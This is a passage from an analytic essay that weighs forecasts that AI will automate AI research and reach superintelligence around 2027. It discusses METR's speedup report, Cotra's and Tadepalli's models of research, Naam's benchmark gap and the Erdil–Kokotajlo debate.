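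The first four rows extend trends, and the last adds the feedback loop. The trends give dates within about a year of one another, and the loop brings the date forward by 5 to 18 months. So this forecast relies on little causal theory beyond the assumption that the curves will continue. The forecast for AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything depends much more on the loop, because only a few months of 2027 would remain for that step.

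The last row is questionable because Lifland and colleagues produced it by discarding at least 96% of the model's runs and keeping the few that matched METR's estimate. When an observation is that unlikely under a model, the observation may be wrong, or the model may be wrong in a way that also makes the remaining runs unreliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting about 1.7 if that was the true value and a 10% chance if AI's real contribution was much smaller. Someone who had given the 1.7 figure a 4% chance of being right should then have raised that to 25%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion, and they called the analysis highly preliminary.

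Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of AI progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. AI improves partly through more training compute and partly through better algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve about two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter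 equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). Tripling that rate with no extra experiment compute then requires nine times the labour.

Cotra raised her estimate of the speedup to roughly ten, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about twelve in informal polls. She thought a naive extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Each step in this argument is a claim about how research works, so a critic can attack the steps separately. Her biological anchors, by contrast, did not cover what researchers were doing.

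Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, did so after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, or four and a half times as much if experiment compute doubles. Tadepalli therefore expected extra experiments to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help did.

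He also found the reported speedups implausible. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models. Tadepalli converted this into a speedup of about 1.3. The question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, so this figure excludes any help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. The comparison still fits his purpose fairly well because METR was also measuring a change from 2025, though the OpenAI answers came from a different company.

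*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on real work inside the companies. Naam estimated that METR's trend implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The gap between the forecasts and performance on real work was also widening.

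This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unaided on messy tasks, and it counts against any forecast that depends on the horizon reaching a fixed length. It counts less against METR's report, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed, and because an assistant that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are quick to spot.

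### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose own simple model had also pointed to 2027, separated two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's report. He wrote that it was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. For that to happen, each improvement in AI has to produce enough extra research to cause a larger improvement, even with a fixed supply of computing power. Yudkowsky had illustrated this condition with neutrons in a nuclear pile. Researchers had roughly doubled their pace without running short of compute for experiments, which counted against economists who expected a shortage to stop them at once, though one could still stop them later.

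That was also the main disagreement when Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, met Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil said the evidence did not justify much confidence that AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with roughly fixed supplies of computing power and real-world data. His median forecast for the automation of all work was 2040.

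Kokotajlo expected AI to take over the whole process of AI research soon, and thought it slightly more likely than not that this would happen in 2027. He based that part of his forecast mostly on extending curves. He then expected progress to accelerate and current weaknesses, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. No company has yet automated its research, so he had no curve to extend for this part and relied on a causal model, as Yudkowsky did when he argued against extending Moore's Law.

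Erdil's doubts are causal too. He named two inputs that better software does not automatically increase, and thought they would probably limit the loop. He did not cite the slow spread of past technologies or the failure of earlier predictions about AI. Tadepalli made the related point that people with long timelines expect a shortage of data from outside AI research to delay the step from automated researchers to AI that beats experts in every field. METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

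Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil can settle the matter from the acceleration so far, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period METR studied. But their forecasts for 2027 differ enough to be informative. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.
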